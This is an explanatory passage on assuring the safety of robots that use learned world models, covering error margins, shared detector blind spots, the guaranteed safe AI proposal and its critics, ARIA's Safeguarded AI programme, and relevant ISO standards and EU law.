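Suppose the barrier is the predicted gap between the mug and the vase, and the latent state contains this gap directly, so *L* is 1. If the world model's estimate of how fast the gap closes is off by up to 1.5 centimetres per second, and α is 0.75 per second, the extra margin is 2 centimetres, so the filter must treat a predicted gap of 2 centimetres as zero.

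Even a small model error can require a large margin. Lutkus and colleagues calculated this margin for the stability of a simulated cart balancing a pole. The largest one-step error was 0.018, but the resulting margin was 3.1, nearly half of the 6.7 allowed in the region they analysed. They estimated these numbers from sampled states, so they describe the result as an illustration, not a rigorous verification.

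### A second margin for what the encoder hides

The margin for model error does not cover facts that the encoder leaves out. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) therefore adds a second margin, equal to the largest difference in true safety between physical situations with the same latent state.

If the encoder records where the mug is but not which way its handle points, the handle could be up to 3 centimetres closer to the vase without changing the latent state. The filter then needs 5 centimetres of clearance, 2 for model error and 3 for the handle. If the shelf never leaves more than 4 centimetres free, the filter cannot prove that any movement is safe, even though many would be.

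For some encoders, no finite margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues considered a cart that balances a pole on a 4-metre track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and turning speed but drops the cart's position. They started two runs with the pole at the same angle, one with the cart still in the middle of the track and the other with it moving and 1.5 metres off centre. The latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout both runs, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

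No monitor that receives only the latent states and the commands could have distinguished these runs, whatever its algorithm. A hidden quantity causes this problem when its effect on safety is unbounded, it never influences the latent state and it does not settle on its own. A hidden quantity that does settle, such as liquid sloshing in a mug, requires only a finite margin.

Mootz and colleagues then trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair also learned to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This cut the second margin from a median of 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. With one choice of α, the estimated margins left some of the track usable for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 ordinary ones that could be compared. Model error did not reflect this improvement and was,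 if anything, slightly larger for the encoders trained to preserve position. All 59 encoders had kept the cart on the track, so the two groups differed in what developers could hope to prove about them, not in how safely they behaved.

A developer cannot calculate either margin from camera recordings alone. Recordings show the prediction error only in situations the robot has been in, but the first margin depends on the largest error in any situation it could reach. The second margin requires knowing which physical situations share a latent state, and a developer cannot measure how much a physical property varies from images that don't capture it. Mootz and colleagues trained their encoders on the cart's true position and speed, which world models that learn from images do not have. A developer could estimate the margins in a simulator or in a laboratory with motion tracking, but the estimates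 might not hold in someone's kitchen. Developers can measure the overlap between safe and unsafe movements using only labelled recordings and use it to compare encoders, but it does not prove that a filter is safe.

### Shared blind spots

How much a second detector reduces misses depends on how often both detectors miss the same situations. Suppose a camera-based monitor and a world model each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, about 10 situations (1%) go undetected. If both miss exactly the same situations, 100 go undetected, and the second detector adds nothing.

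The true combined rate depends on why the detectors miss. Say 80 of the 1,000 situations involve clear glass, which neither detector recognizes, and each detector also misses 20 of the other 920 at random. Both miss the 80 glass cases and, on average, fewer than one of the others. The combined rate is about 8%, eight times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

This is a realistic concern for a robot whose policy, world model and monitor were trained on the same recordings. Some monitors also use the world model's image encoder. The tests with a slippery floor showed that an ensemble does not solve the problem.

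Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow developers to multiply the failure rates of redundant parts only if they can show that the failures are independent. To show this directly, the developer has to test both detectors on the same dangerous situations. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer needs 300 such situations without a joint miss to support a combined failure rate below 1%. A different kind of sensor makes a better second detector than another network trained on the same images. For example, an ultrasonic sensor can detect a glass vase that a camera misses, although soft cloth may absorb its signal.

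### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can never justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that a failure is impossible or set an upper limit on its probability.

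"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets a higher standard for world models than predicting images. It ranks them from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Most world models used in robotics are trained black-box simulators, which are only at level 1. At level 3, human experts have checked the model's causes and effects, and at level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics.

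The model's errors also limit the guarantee. If the world model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps a minute. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety for that minute is only 55%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 60,000, which the developer has to establish separately.

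Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that a model can be reliable without being precise. If the model allows for every direction and speed a worker could choose, and the verifier checks them all, the model does not need to predict where the worker will walk. This works for the warehouse robot but requires large gaps between robots and people. It is harder to apply to a home. In their example of a household robot, no harm must come to humans and the model should cover different layouts and tasks, but they do not explain how to write down either requirement.

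*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that speed limits and boundaries are easier to specify than the intention behind a new instruction. For example, a person who tells a robot to "put the mug on the shelf" expects it not to break a vase in the process, even though the instruction doesn't mention one.

### Critics and current status

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only errors in the program, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that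 somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, so the proposal moves the problem without solving it.

Part of Dickson's critique targets proofs that failure is impossible, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a proof that its probability stays below some limit. But the objection about the world model applies to both kinds of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and want developers to be able to audit the world model or monitor it during operation. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup takes over if they do not. For a robot with a learned world model, the proof therefore depends on the same imperfect warning signs that any other supervisor uses.

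The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has moved away from robots. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to train specialized AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards is less likely than before.

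The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. Projects from the first round continue, and the programme ends in 2027. Faster proof-writing by AI makes the verifier easier to build, but it does not show that a model of a physical object, such as a sagging bag of flour, is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as hard to construct.

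### Trusting learned parts as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby assume the opposite, that developers will not be able to assure the AI itself. They distinguish a trustworthiness approach, in which developers try to make the learned parts reliable through training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails, from a dependability approach, in which developers try to design the system to need as little trust in those parts as possible. In the dependability approach, several layers of simpler systems guard the complex one, and at least some layers are conventional components that engineers can verify thoroughly.

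A learned world model inside a supervisor goes against this principle, because it guards one learned component with another. The supervisor can limit the risk by letting the world model add restrictions but never remove any. If the laser scanner detects a person within braking distance, the robot stops, whatever the world model predicts. If the scanner detects nothing but the world model predicts that a worker will step out from behind a rack, the robot slows down. A wrong prediction can cause a needless delay or fail to add protection, but it cannot remove existing protection.

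This arrangement suits the warehouse robot better than the arm. No conventional sensor measures whether a bag of flour is about to spill, so the world model may be the only safeguard there. The developer can then reduce the harm from a miss, for example by limiting the arm's speed and force.

Zou (2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a June article from the University of York. A world model estimates what is likely to happen, whereas assurance is justified confidence that the system stays acceptably safe, including when its sensors degrade or its assumptions fail. In Zou's example, a model has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. That correlation does not establish how much less safe the vehicle becomes when its own view deteriorates, or when it should stop.

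The argument needs qualifying for robots, whose world models do predict the results of interventions because they take the robot's own actions as input. But these models usually have no input for a worn brake or a dirty lens, and they cannot predict the effects of such changes without data that include them. Zou does not reject current world models and plans to propose a causal kind that represents assumptions and operating limits explicitly. Until such models have been tested, developers have to record those limits outside the world model.

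### What standards and law require

Safety standards for robots mostly predate learned controllers. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Standards are generally voluntary, but manufacturers usually show that a machine meets EU law by complying with standards the EU has officially recognized.

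The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, specifies safety functions, such as stopping and limiting speed, and how reliable they must be. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the workplace built around it. The standard includes no test for the accuracy of a learned world model, so a developer who uses one for a safety function has to justify its reliability in some other way, which is much harder than justifying a conventional scanner and brake.

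ISO 25785-1 is intended for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids working without fences were not ready. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose failure could hurt someone. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which distinguishes an AI system that performs a safety function from one that a conventional safety function guards. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a similar distinction.

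The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about machines that learn. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The control systems of such machines must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety system's decisions and keep the data for a year. These rules clearly matter for a supervisor that retrains its world model during operation, but it is less clear how they apply to a network that stays fixed after training.

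The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, enable human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after sale. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Which duties apply to a particular robot will depend on how the amended act and the Machinery Regulation divide responsibility for machinery.

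Neither law sets a maximum prediction error or defines when a world model has become too inaccurate to use, so developers have to choose and defend those limits. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating reliability as a continuing process rather than certifying it once. It asks developers to document the conditions they assumed, the uncertainty they measured, how monitoring and fallbacks work, and the system's known weaknesses. For the arm at the shelf, the document could state that nobody has tested it with clear glass, and a buyer would learn more from that than from 300 clean runs with an opaque vase.
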